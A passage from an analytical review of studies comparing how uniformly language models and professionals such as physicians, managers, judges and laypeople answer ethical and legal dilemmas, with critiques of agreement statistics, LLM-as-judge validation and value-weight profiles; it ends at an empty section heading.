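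For their main experiment, Ozturk Birim and colleagues wrote thirty business scenarios with deliberately ambiguous instructions. In one, a company has built an AI companion so engaging that its testers are becoming emotionally dependent on it. The company's constitution forbids such features, but a new investor wants people to use the product every day. Management has to choose between rapid expansion, a slower launch with safeguards, and a product under medical supervision. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended a course of action for each scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rated the recommendations from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including how well they were justified and whether an experienced executive would agree.

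To check the judge, 16 practising managers rated ten of the recommendations on the same criteria, giving 40 ratings per manager. The judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the average of the managers' ratings, while the average correlation across the 120 pairs of managers was only 0.158. Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that the judge matches the experts' collective opinion more consistently than any single expert matches another. Taken literally, this can't be right, because at least one pair of managers had a correlation of 0.88, which is higher than the judge's 0.715.

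More generally, an average is much easier to match than an individual, because averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each manager and leaves what they have in common. The managers had to match each other's peculiarities but the judge didn't, so a fair test would also compare each manager with an average.

The published figures allow an estimate of how well a manager would have done. Suppose that the managers are interchangeable, that each one's ratings have a variance of 1, and that every pair has the same correlation r. The average of m managers then has a variance of [1 + (m − 1)r] / m. Another manager's covariance with that average is still r. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

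correlation of one manager with the average of m others = r / √{[1 + (m − 1)r] / m}

With r = 0.158 and m = 15, the variance of the average is 3.212/15, or 0.214, and its square root is 0.463. The correlation is 0.158/0.463, or about 0.34.

So it is fairer to compare the judge's 0.715 with 0.34 than with 0.158. The judge's correlation is still higher, but by a factor of about two instead of four and a half. The ratio is similar for single managers. Under the same assumptions, the judge would correlate at about 0.33 with one manager, compared with 0.158 between two managers. The estimate is rough because the formula is exact for ordinary correlations and the study used rank correlations. The managers also weren't fully interchangeable, as the pair at 0.88 suggests. Directly correlating each of the 16 managers with the other 15 would remove the need for the assumption.

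The managers' ratings were also very high, with averages on the four criteria from 4.45 to 4.66 out of 5, compared with 3.20 to 4.10 for the judge. When nearly every rating is a 4 or a 5, there is little variation to correlate. Two managers who both consider almost every recommendation excellent can have a correlation near zero, just as the two managers who nearly always advised silence had a kappa of zero. The figure of 0.158 therefore doesn't show that the managers disagreed much, since they may have largely agreed that the recommendations were good.

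A correlation also ignores whether one rater scores consistently higher than another. The judge was about a point stricter than the managers on average, and only 57.5% of its ratings fell within one point of theirs. Its ratings showed reasonably well which recommendations the managers preferred, but poorly reflected how good the managers thought they were.

### Leaving one person out

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turn the fairer comparison into a general procedure in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They leave out each person in turn and measure how well that person and the model each match the rest of the panel. For a question with fixed options, the score on each case is the share of the remaining people who gave the same answer. The model passes if, for at least half of the panel, it does about as well as the person left out or better. The test allows the model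 a small margin because it is cheaper than a person.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) explains why the comparison needs human scores. Researchers often score a model against the majority answer, but people disagree with the majority too, so even a person would not get full marks. Unless researchers know how a person would score, they can't tell whether the model's score is good.

On Tom's case, however, a model that always advises silence scores at least as high as every manager under this procedure, although nine of the twenty managers would advise a warning. A manager who advises a warning matches 8 of the 19 others, while the model matches 11 of those 19. A manager who advises silence matches 10 of the 19 others, and so does the model. On average, the model matches 55% of the panel, while a manager matches 47.9% of his colleagues.

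The test is meant for tasks where people share a view and differ mostly through error, so this isn't a flaw. Omar and colleagues say their own version is meant for such tasks. It replaces one human answer per case with the model's and checks that the panel's agreement doesn't fall too far, so a model that makes the panel more uniform passes easily. They recommend it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and they propose separate tests within groups when the aim is to represent different perspectives.

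He and colleagues use a test better suited to studying uniformity. The panel's alpha has to stay about the same when the model replaces a person, so a model can fail by raising agreement too much as well as by lowering it. But the effect of replacing one member shrinks in proportion to the panel's size. When they replaced one of 43 raters of political statements with random labels, alpha fell only from 0.098 to 0.090, so a very unusual member could have little effect on the alpha of a panel that size.

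### Many cases, few models

Most studies have far more cases than models, which limits what their margins of error mean. Mitsuyama and colleagues give a 95% interval of 72.9% to 84.7% for their models' agreement, which they calculated by bootstrapping. They repeated the following step 10,000 times: draw a new set of cases at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the agreement. Because they used the same five models each time, the interval shows how much the result might change with other cases of the same kind, but not with other models.

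The choice of models made a large difference in this study. In 19 of the 59 cases, four models gave one answer and the fifth gave the other. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave the differing answer in 13 of those cases. The published counts imply that the other four models agreed between 86% and 88% of the time. That range lies outside the interval for all five models, so leaving out Llama changed the result more than the interval suggests a new set of cases would.

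Counting pairs can hide how little information there is about models. Five models answering 59 cases give 590 comparisons, but these come from only five models, each of which appears in four of the ten pairs. In the invented layoff table, four of five models advised silence. If those five were a random sample of all models, the share of all models that advise silence could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. But researchers usually pick well-known models instead of sampling at random, and it isn't clear what wider population those models represent.

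Asking one model the same question twenty times and getting identical answers is decent evidence that the model gives that answer at least 83% of the time. Two hundred identical answers would raise that figure to about 98%, but they would still be about one model, one version and one wording.

Researchers can resample the models as well as the cases. Chandak and colleagues did this for the average divergence between their twelve models and got an interval of 0.058 to 0.146. This interval is wide, but it gives a better idea of how much twelve models can show about models in general than resampling the cases alone would.

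### What a comparison has to report

A reader can check a claim that models are more uniform than professionals if the researchers report:

- how many people and how many models answered, and how many times each of them answered the same case;
- how many cases and options there were, and what share of the answers each option received, so that others can work out chance agreement;
- raw agreement alongside a corrected figure, with the formula for the correction;
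- results for the cases on which the professionals split, separately from the rest;
- a human yardstick calculated in the same way as the model's score, with individuals against individuals or everyone against the same kind of average;
- how far the result moves with different cases, and how far it moves when any one model is left out.

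## Evidence from physicians

Four studies have measured how much language models' answers to medical ethics cases vary, and three of them gave the same cases to physicians. The results consistently show that a single model usually gives the same answer when asked about a case again, even where physicians are badly divided. The results are mixed on whether different models agree with each other more than physicians do. Models agreed far more often than physicians in one study and about equally often in another. In a third, the result depends on whether one compares the choices or the values inferred from them.

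### One model asked ten times

The best evidence on single models comes from Chandak and colleagues, who built VALUEPRISM, a set of fifty clinical dilemmas meant to divide physicians. In 24 of the fifty cases, no more than 70% of the 25 physicians chose the same option. Fleiss' kappa for the panel was only 0.244, and the median decision entropy was 0.855 bits.

For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy across ten repeats was 0, so each of them gave the same recommendation all ten times on at least half of the cases. A typical model gave at least nine matching answers on about four fifths of the cases. On the remaining ten or so, its answers split eight to two or more evenly. The average entropy over all models and cases, calculated from the published figures, was about 0.21 bits, less than half the 0.47 bits produced by one differing answer in ten.

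A model's answers might still vary more on the cases that divide physicians, which would be a weak kind of distributional pluralism. Chandak and colleagues tested this by correlating each model's entropy with the panel's across the fifty cases. The average correlation was −0.005. It was −0.021 in an earlier version of the paper, *What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (2026), which had twenty physicians, and individual models ranged from −0.18 to 0.20. The test can't rule out a weak link in any one model, because many of the model's entropies are tied at 0 and a correlation over fifty cases has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant. But if such a link were common, the average over twelve models should have been above zero.

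The original prompt told the models to pick an option, which might have made them sound more decided than they were. So the researchers removed that instruction for ten of the models and left only the sentence that cast the model as an experienced physician. About 99% of the replies still recommended one of the two options. The median share of cases with near-perfect agreement fell only from 80% to 77%. However, the prompt still listed the two options, which patients don't usually do when they describe a problem to a chatbot.

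Chandak and colleagues tested whether models repeat themselves because they read the same words each time. They reworded the phrases in each case that carried an ethical consideration, such as what the patient wants, and gave the cases to three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). They changed between 20% and 100% of the words in a phrase but kept its meaning, and asked each model ten times. On average, fewer than 9% of replies departed from the model's usual recommendation at every level of rewording, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. When the researchers reversed the meaning of a phrase, so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other, the figure rose to 23%.

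Chandak and colleagues conclude that the models respond to values rather than surface wording. The contrast supports them, but only 23% of the replies changed when a consideration was reversed. The unchanged replies might be correct if the other considerations in the case outweighed the reversed one, or they might mean that the models pay too little attention to what patients want. The physicians didn't see the altered cases, so there is no human figure for comparison.

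In their October 2026 audit of sixty cases, Mitsuyama and colleagues ran an easier test of consistency. They put each case to each model three times at temperature 0, which minimises randomness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3-8B never changed an answer. GPT-5 gave the same answer all three times on 95% of the cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 90% and DeepSeek-R1 on 85%. DeepSeek-R1's answers therefore varied on nine of the sixty cases, so setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee that an organisation's chatbot will always answer the same question the same way.

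A model's recommendations can also change from one version to the next, even when each version is consistent. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues ran the fifty cases again on GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.2. The new model was more consistent, with near-perfect agreement on 92% of the cases instead of 80%. But its usual recommendation differed from the old model's on six of the fifty cases (12%), so a hospital that upgraded would have received the opposite advice on those cases.

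### What the written replies contain

A model that always recommends the same option can still give the reasons against it. For every case, Chandak and colleagues knew which values favoured each option. They filtered out sentences that only repeated the facts, then had a small model label the remaining sentences in each reply by the values they discussed. A reply scored 1 for coverage if it mentioned every value on both sides, and 0.5 if it mentioned all the values on one side and none on the other. The average score was 0.86.

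This figure is probably a little too high. Two reviewers accepted the labels on about 86% of the sentences they checked, and many of the errors they found inflated coverage by labeling routine remarks, such as follow-up plans, that had no clear connection to the value. The researchers didn't score physicians' explanations in the same way, and physicians' comments on the cases were optional. The figure therefore shows that the models usually mention both sides, but not whether they do so more or less often than physicians.

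A second score, for the amount of space given to the values, averaged 0.61. Chandak and colleagues suggest that models may write more about the values that support their recommendation. That is plausible, but the score averages over both sides of the case, so it can't show which side got more space.

### Three models and twelve physicians

None of these results shows whether two different models would give the same advice. Soffer and colleagues studied this in 2024 with GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, which are now old models. Each model wrote 416 questions, two in each of four categories for each of the ethics manual's 52 topics. All three models answered all 1,248 questions, and each of the twelve physicians answered about a tenth of them.

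The models agreed with each other 76.8% of the time, compared with 55.9% for the physicians. A physician and a model agreed 57.9% of the time, so a physician was about as likely to share a model's answer as another physician's.

The design behind the 21-point gap favours the models in at least one way, because they wrote the questions. Soffer and colleagues partly allowed for this by leaving each model's answers to its own questions, where agreement was between 81% and 84%, out of the 76.8%. Agreement was lower when models answered each other's questions, for example 70.7% for GPT-4 on Gemini's and 75.0% for Gemini on GPT-4's. But language models still wrote all of these questions. If a model tends to phrase one option as the balanced, professional thing to do, another model trained on similar text may recognise it more readily than a physician does. The study has no questions written by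 physicians, so it can't show how much this matters.

It is also unclear how far agreement exceeded chance in either group, because the main text doesn't give the number of options per question. With two options, used equally often, kappa would be about 0.54 for the models and 0.12 for the physicians, whose agreement would be barely above chance. With four options, used equally often, it would be about 0.69 and 0.41. The models agree more than the physicians in both cases, but the physicians' kappa is much higher with four options than with two.

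The physicians' figure might also rest on fewer comparisons than it seems to. The paper's totals imply that each physician rated 41 questions from each model, or 123 altogether. The paper describes these as a random sample but doesn't specify whether all twelve physicians received the same one. If they did, any two of them can be compared on 123 questions. If each received a separate sample, two physicians would share only about twelve questions on average, and the 55.9% would come from roughly 800 comparisons instead of about 8,100. Even 800 would be enough to distinguish 55.9% from 76.8%, but the paper's heatmap of agreement between individual physicians would mean very little.

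Some of the physicians' disagreement may reflect where they work. The questions followed an American manual, but the physicians came from countries with different rules on matters such as confidentiality for adolescents. A panel from one country might have agreed more. All three models, by contrast, presumably learned from much the same mixture of texts.

The models' agreement varied widely by topic. It was 93.1% on expert witnesses and 91.7% on decisions about reproduction, but 63.9% on physician-assisted suicide, 61.1% on conflicts of interest and 55.6% on placebo controls. With 52 topics and only 24 questions on each, some of the extremes will be due to chance. But the overall figure clearly combines topics on which the models nearly always agreed with some on which they agreed little more than the physicians did overall.

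### Cases on which physicians agree

Physicians sometimes largely agree about ethics cases. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of five physicians and three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5) to 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy. Fleiss' kappa was 0.77 among the physicians and 0.73 among the models. If "yes" and "no" were about equally common, two physicians gave the same answer to a case roughly 88% of the time, and two models roughly 86%.

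Here the models were no more uniform than the physicians, probably because of the choice of cases. Professionals can be as consistent as models when they share a rule and know it. In one case, a teacher takes a nine-year-old with a broken elbow to the emergency department. She needs surgery, but not urgently, and the question is whether the surgeon can proceed. A surgeon would normally need a parent's consent, so this is not a dilemma in the sense used here. In a harder case, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attacks refuses treatment from an ambulance crew, although he seems to know who and where he is. Even so, medical ethics has a fairly settled view of competent patients who refuse treatment.

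More surprisingly, the models and the physicians often agreed on different answers, which measuring the models' agreement with each other would not reveal. Mugu and colleagues compared each model with the physicians' majority answer and found a kappa of 0 for Gemini, 0.14 for Llama and 0.32 for GPT-4o. The models matched the majority on 22, 26 and 27 of the 44 cases, respectively, while tossing a coin would match it on about 22.

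Part of the gap may come from how the models interpreted the questions. Gemini answered that Rachel's surgeon could proceed because surgery was in her best interest. It seems to have interpreted "can" medically, while the physicians took it to mean "is permitted to". The researchers also counted a missing answer from a model as "no". They don't report how often this happened, but if several models declined the same question, this rule would record them as agreeing with each other.

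In a second phase, Mugu and colleagues changed the prompts but not the models. They reworded questions, added worked examples and hints, and asked the models to reason step by step. They stopped when they could no longer reduce the number of answers that differed from the physicians'. GPT-4o then matched the majority on 39 cases, Gemini on 38 and Llama on 40, with kappas of 0.77, 0.73 and 0.82.

This shows that a model's answers can depend heavily on how someone asks, and that people who know which answers they want can usually get them. It doesn't show that the models became better at medical ethics. The researchers adjusted the prompts and measured the improvement on the same 44 cases, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would do on new ones. The reworded version of Rachel's case also asks whether the surgeon has "the necessary consent and authority", and mentioning consent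 makes the answer easy to find.

### Whether models agree more than physicians do

The results on agreement between respondents look like this when set side by side:

| Study | Models with each other | Physicians with each other | Models with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soffer and colleagues | 76.8% | 55.9% | 57.9% |
| Mugu and colleagues | kappa 0.73 | kappa 0.77 | kappa 0 to 0.32, against the majority |
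| Chandak and colleagues | 60–92%, depending on the pair | 38–82%, depending on the pair; kappa 0.244 | 28–76%, depending on the pair |
| Mitsuyama and colleagues | 79.0%; kappa 0.55 | not measured | not measured |

Mitsuyama and colleagues had no physician panel, so their study can't show whether models answer more uniformly than physicians. Their models' kappa of 0.55 isn't comparable to the 0.244 of Chandak and colleagues' physicians, because the cases were too different. Mitsuyama and colleagues' scenarios had a median length of 18 words, and the researchers rated only eight of the sixty as hard. Physicians might well have agreed on most of the sixty.

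The audit shows that models can differ noticeably even on short, simple cases. All five models gave the same answer on 32 of the 59 cases they all answered. Llama-3-8B endorsed the proposed action in 17% of its answers, while the other four did so in 39% to 44% of theirs. Agreement was 92% on public health and policy cases and 60% on research ethics cases, where kappa was 0.18, but each category had only nine or ten cases.

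That leaves VALUEPRISM as the best test, since physicians reviewed its cases and removed those with a clear answer. The models agreed with each other more than the physicians did on the choices themselves. Chandak and colleagues give only the range across pairs, but the physicians' average can be estimated from their kappa of 0.244. If each option drew about half of the votes, two physicians agreed on about 62% of the cases. The two models that agreed least did so on 60%, so almost any two models agreed at least as often as an average pair of physicians.

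This comparison is slightly unfair to the physicians. Each model's choice was the majority of ten replies, which removes most of its wavering, while each physician answered once. Suppose that physicians were as changeable as the volunteers in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study, who changed between 6% and 20% of their answers when they saw a case again. If c is the share of answers that change and A is the observed agreement, the agreement between the physicians' usual answers would be

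½ + (A − ½) / (1 − 2c)

With A at 0.62, this gives between 64% and 70%. The correction narrows the gap, but many pairs of models would probably still be above that range.

The evidence for greater agreement between models is reasonably good for choices in real dilemmas, although most of it comes from one set of fifty cases and one panel of American physicians. It disappears when the cases have answers that physicians know, or when the comparison is between values instead of choices.

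### How models can agree on choices and differ in values

Chandak and colleagues worked backwards from choices to values. They used four principles that are standard in medical ethics. Autonomy means following the patient's own wishes, beneficence means doing what is best for the patient, nonmaleficence means not causing harm that could have been foreseen, and justice means weighing the patient's interests fairly against everyone else's. Each option in a case scores +1 on a principle if it promotes it, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's score from the first's gives a difference Δ for each principle. The researchers then looked for the four weights w that best predicted a respondent's choices:

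log-odds of choosing the first option = Σ wᵥΔᵥ

A respondent who keeps choosing what the patient wants, whatever it costs on the other principles, gets a large weight for autonomy. To compare respondents, Chandak and colleagues converted the weights into shares that add up to 1:

πᵥ = exp(wᵥ / 0.262) / Σ exp(wᵤ / 0.262)

where the sum runs over all four principles. They chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated respondents.

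Models with different values can make the same choice. In an invented example, model X gives nonmaleficence a weight of 0.8, model Y gives justice a weight of 0.8, and both give each other value 0.2. They face a case where the first option avoids harm and is fair to other patients, and the second does what the patient asks. The log-odds are 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8 for both models, so they favour the first option equally. But X's profile is 77% nonmaleficence and Y's is 77% justice, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is 0.47, almost five times the average between the real models.

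X and Y would differ mainly on cases that set avoiding harm against fairness. Only 12 of the fifty cases in VALUEPRISM do this, while 28 set avoiding harm against autonomy. Two models with quite different priorities could therefore give the same answer in a large majority of cases.

Something similar seems to happen with the real models. Claude Opus 4.5 gave 53% of its weight to nonmaleficence, DeepSeek Chat gave 45% to justice, and GPT-5.2 gave 68% to beneficence. The models' average divergence of 0.0998 was not significantly below the physicians' 0.1135. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.064 to 0.040, so the study couldn't rule out a fairly large difference. At the lower end, the models would be less than half as diverse as the physicians.

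The physicians' profiles can also look more alike than their choices do. A physician's answers may depend on things the four principles don't capture, such as experience with similar patients, and some answers may be careless. Either would shrink the weights towards zero and move the profile towards 25% for each principle. That would help explain why a panel that disagreed so much about individual cases wasn't clearly more diverse in its values. Only 11 of the 25 physicians had weights that differed significantly from equal weights, compared with 10 of the 12 models. However, the models could reach significance more easily because the analysis counted ten nearly identical replies as ten separate observations.

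The models were also much more alike than the physicians on one principle, autonomy, which the averages do not show. The models gave autonomy between 6% and 31% of the weight, while the physicians gave it between 17% and 81%. Six of the twelve models gave it less weight than any physician on the panel did, and all twelve gave it less than the 44% in the physicians' pooled profile. GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro were further from the pooled profile than 95% of individual physicians were. A patient who got a second opinion from another chatbot might therefore get a different view of fairness or harm, but probably not one that gave much more weight to her own wishes.

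These shares exaggerate the differences in behaviour, because dividing the weights by 0.262 magnifies the gaps between them. GPT-5.2 gives beneficence eleven times the share of autonomy (68% against 6%), which corresponds to a difference of about 0.63 between the original weights. When one option is a single step better for beneficence and a single step worse for autonomy, the fitted model predicts that GPT-5.2 would choose beneficence about 65% of the time and the pooled physicians about 47%. This difference would matter to patients, but it is much smaller than the shares suggest.

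The profiles also depend on who scored the options. Chandak and colleagues recalculated them using labels from eight physicians who had not seen the original scores. The models closest to the panel and those furthest from it stayed the same, but only six of the twelve models kept the same top value, and only two kept all four values in the same order. Claims about how far a model is from physicians are therefore safer than claims about which value it puts first.

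Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the models' reasons directly, without using the weights. They read the explanations for the seven cases on which all five models answered yes and for seven of those on which all five answered no, without knowing which model had written each one. In two of the seven "no" cases, the models gave materially different reasons for rejecting the same action. Fourteen cases are too few to show how common this is.

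## Evidence from managers, judges and assessors

There is much less evidence on managers than on physicians. A direct test would give the same ethical cases to a panel of working managers and to several models, then compare how much the answers vary within each group. None of the three management studies below does that. One has experienced executives but no dilemmas, another has a workplace dilemma but no human respondents, and the third has both people and models but tests them on setting prices and ordering newspapers. The business-ambiguity study by Ozturk Birim and colleagues included 16 managers, but they rated a model's recommendations and did not answer the scenarios. Studies of judges, examiners and benefit assessors come closer to a direct test, and their results are mixed.

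### What executives like to ask

Arnaud Chevallier, Frédéric Dalsace and José Parra Moyano study the questions executives ask before making decisions. They distinguish five types: investigative (what do we know?), speculative (what if?), productive (how do we get it done?), interpretive (what does it mean?) and subjective (what is nobody saying?). Their self-assessment compares these types in pairs and converts a person's preferences into shares of 100 points. Powerful Problem Solving's *Don't let your LLM drive* (2026) gives detailed results for 1,674 executives from programmes at IMD, a Swiss business school, and for 13 models that each took the assessment 200 times in late 2025.

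The 13 models and five types of question give 65 comparisons with the executives. A model's scores varied less than the executives' in 88% of these comparisons, and its average differed significantly from theirs in 49 of the 65. All 13 models gave fewer points to productive questions than the executives did, and all but one gave more to interpretive questions.

The 88% figure compares the variation across one model's repeated answers with the variation between 1,674 people, the same mismatch as in Chandak and colleagues' study of physicians. It also leaves out the differences between the models' averages, which were large. The 49 significant results are less impressive than they sound, because small differences can be significant with this many responses. The five comparisons for each model are also not independent, since a model that gives one type more points has to give another fewer.

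The assessment also measures which questions a respondent prefers to ask, which is quite different from making an ethical choice. A manager who likes speculative questions could advise Ruth either to warn Tom or to stay silent. At most, the study suggests that a manager who keeps consulting the same chatbot will hear a narrower range of questions than a group of colleagues would raise.

### A colleague who may be impaired

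The workplace study that INSEAD Knowledge describes is much closer to Ruth's situation. The researchers asked eight models for advice about a colleague who shows signs of possible impairment in a job where mistakes could do serious damage. The models could recommend handling the matter informally or reporting it officially. The researchers set the case in seven settings, including healthcare, aviation, finance and construction, and varied the level of risk, the strength of the evidence and whether there was a formal duty to report.

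In its standard mode, Mistral never recommended a formal report, even when patients or passengers might have been in danger. Gemini encouraged openness when little was at stake but moved quickly towards formal intervention as the risk rose. ChatGPT described reporting to the personnel department as a routine step, and DeepSeek focused on liability and fitness for duty.

This is evidence that models differ considerably on a management dilemma. However, the article describes the tendencies of only four of the eight models and gives no counts, so readers can't calculate how often any two models agreed. No managers answered the scenarios either, and eight managers might have differed as much or more.

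The models' advice depended mainly on potential physical harm. At a given level of risk, adding an explicit duty to report made little difference. This is surprising, because a manager who is obliged to report but only speaks to the person privately has broken a rule, whatever the risk. Some models may already have recommended a report in every dangerous case, so the duty couldn't make them recommend one more often. That can't explain Mistral's answers, because it never recommended a report, even when the duty was explicit.

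### Tasks with a best answer

Feng and colleagues had people and models play the seller in an auction. The seller sets a reserve price before seeing any bids. The highest bidder wins if their bid meets the reserve, and pays either the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is higher. If the two highest bids are 60 and 40, a reserve of 30 brings in 40, a reserve of 50 brings in 50, and a reserve of 70 brings in nothing. Sellers knew how the bidders' valuations were distributed, played 60 rounds and saw their profit after each one.

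People's reserve prices had a standard deviation two to three times as large as the models'. The human spread includes both differences between sellers and each seller's changes from round to round. Some of it comes from people's known tendency to set a higher reserve when there are more bidders, which is a mistake because the best reserve doesn't depend on how many bidders there are.

Because it doesn't, the best reserve is easiest to find for a single bidder. If F(r) is the probability that the bidder values the item at less than r, the seller's expected profit is

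r × [1 − F(r)]

In one version of the auction, F(r) = (r/100)^(1/3), so most valuations are low. Expected profit is highest where its slope is zero:

1 − (4/3)(r/100)^(1/3) = 0

which gives a reserve of about 42. In the other version, F(r) = (r/100)³, so most valuations are high, and the same calculation gives about 63. The average human reserve was 27.3, well below both. The models' averages were lower still, between 16.1 and 23.4, so on average the more uniform group was further from the best price.

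This did not reduce the models' earnings, which were between 33.0 and 34.5 per round, compared with 32.8 for people. A reserve price that is too low does little harm when several people are bidding, but one that is too high can lose the sale.

Feng and colleagues also tried to make the models vary as people do. Telling the models to seek or avoid risk moved their decisions in the expected direction but didn't produce the range of behaviour seen in people. When the researchers gave the models part of a real person's record to continue, the gap between models and people narrowed but didn't close. Nanyang Technological University concludes that companies should be cautious about using models to generate synthetic data on human decisions. The experiments are better evidence for that conclusion than for any claim about ethical advice.

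The other task, known as the newsvendor problem, has a best answer too. A vendor orders newspapers before knowing how many people will want one, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 300. With a purchase cost c and a selling price p, the best order is

q* = 300 × (p − c) / p

A vendor who buys at 3 and sells at 12 should therefore order 225 copies. Feng and colleagues again found that the models used stable strategies with little variation. But a vendor who orders 150 copies just earns less on average, and isn't expressing a different value, as a manager who warns Tom might be. The human data for the auction came from earlier experiments at an American university, and the profiles listed a field of study, so many of the subjects were probably students, not professional sellers.

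One of the experiments with judges also had a right answer. The task was to determine which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* covers an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner, a law professor, discussed the experiment. The human judges were inconsistent and occasionally made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules with complete consistency and made no mistakes.

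Here at least some of the professional disagreement was error, and the models were accurate as well as uniform. This is good evidence for using models to check technical rulings, but much weaker evidence about cases in which the rules leave the judge a choice.

### Law against fairness

In other experiments, the legal rule and a sense of fairness conflict. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, now an old model.

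Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy, much as law students had in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make it behave more like a judge, but none worked.

Tech.co's *Study*, a news report, says that sympathy swayed the judges 65% of the time, that the students followed precedent 85% of the time and that GPT-4o did so in over 90% of cases. The judges' figure can't be ranked against the other two, because it measures the influence of sympathy and they measure adherence to precedent. The percentages are also rough, since there were only about eight judges per version and one judge's vote could change a version's result by around 12 percentage points.

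The experiment shows more about what influences a decision than about how much judges disagree when they read exactly the same file. But a judge who responds to sympathy will treat legally identical appeals differently, which adds to the variation defendants face. Whether that is a fault depends on whether sympathy should count. Posner pointed out in his lecture that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want them as judges.

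In law, Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to testing uniformity on real dilemmas. They ran six experiments with short cases in which a legal rule conflicts with what seems just in the circumstances. The respondents were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. Across about 50,000 decisions, the models varied far less than the humans.

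Unlike people, the models mostly didn't weigh law and justice against each other. They largely ignored justice when Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide based on justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents had little effect. Telling them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people.

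This may explain much of the low spread. Suppose a tenant pays her rent a day late because her bank's computers failed, and the lease allows the landlord to evict her. Judges who consider both the lease and the circumstances have to decide how far the bank's failure excuses her, and they will disagree. A model that considers only the lease would give the same answer every time, because it only has to decide whether the lease allows the eviction, which is an easier question.

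The models mostly followed whichever standard the instruction named, which is roughly what steerable pluralism requires. This could help explain the odd result about the duty to report. The law experiments told models which standard to apply, but a manager asking for help with a worrying colleague doesn't name one, so a reporting duty is only one fact among many. The studies used different cases and mostly different models, so this explanation is a guess.

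In *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) found that language models similarly tended not to balance competing considerations. They gave three older OpenAI models 41 versions of the trolley problem and related dilemmas, in which saving several people means sacrificing one. Each model answered between 25 and 100 times, and they compared the results with earlier answers from ordinary people. The models generally favoured sacrificing the one more than people did. GPT-4 essentially ignored an instruction to treat every life as inviolable. The newer o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance the inviolability of life against the number of lives saved, even when the prompt asked it to.

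GPT-4o's answers also vary less than people's on questions about contracts. According to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, when the other party to a contract faces real hardship, people sometimes waive their rights or share the loss. GPT-4o almost never shares the loss and nearly always chooses to enforce the contract.

In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner reports that models disagree about whether to breach a contract, and argues that choosing a model has become an exercise of legal judgement. Rizner works for a company that sells legal software and so has some interest in concluding that the choice matters. But the reported disagreement fits the workplace study, where one model's steady answer was a poor predictor of another's.

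### What counts as reasonable

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, compared people with a group of models instead of one model at a time. They asked 500 online volunteers and 26 models from six companies for 25 quantities that the law leaves to judgement, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs, or how many days the government can detain an immigrant before deportation. About half of the volunteers gave the reasonable quantity and the rest gave the ideal one, so the main comparison uses roughly 250 people. Each model answered every question 20 times.

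The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers were closer together. Most models gave 24 hours as the landlord's notice period, and at least half of their answers put the price of a demonstration permit at exactly $50. Patel and colleagues note that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule. In the landlord case, this may be partly because some places have a 24-hour rule, which a model could have learned.

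The models' answers varied more than people's on some questions. Patel and colleagues list the median absolute deviation for 22 questions. This is the median distance between the answers and the group's median, so it is 0 whenever more than half of the answers are identical. It was smaller for the models on 13 questions, equal on four and larger on five. One of the five was immigrant detention, with a deviation of 60 days for the models and 8 for people. The significance test detects a difference in spread in either direction, so questions like this one also count towards the 20.

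The models' answers were more spread out partly because they allowed much longer detention, with a median of 90 days against 10 for people. Relative to the median, the models' spread was slightly smaller (0.67 against 0.8). The models' answers also favoured governments and companies on several other questions. For example, their median for the reasonable length of a non-compete agreement was 12 months, twice the human median.

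Before comparing the groups, the researchers removed outliers. For each question, they took the range covered by the middle half of the answers and dropped any answer that fell more than 1.5 times the width of that range beyond either end. On some questions, at least half of the models' answers were identical, which made the width zero. For those, the researchers dropped only answers more than three standard deviations from the average.

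Patel and colleagues argue that trimming makes their test of uniformity cautious, because human answers are naturally more scattered and trimming brings the two groups closer together. That is reasonable for spread, but when there is no correct answer, an extreme answer may be a sincere opinion. If the middle half of people's answers on immigrant detention had run from 3 to 30 days, the cut-off would have been 70.5 days, and the rule would have removed anyone who gave the models' typical answer of 90. Trimming can therefore hide real human disagreement and make people and models look further apart than they are.

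These respondents weren't professionals either. On average they spent 6 minutes and 41 seconds on the 25 questions and a short questionnaire about themselves, or at most 16 seconds per question, so some of the variation in their answers probably comes from quick guesses. Legal professionals might have agreed with each other more. The study therefore shows that models are usually more uniform than the public, but not that they are more uniform than judges.

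### Assessors and examiners

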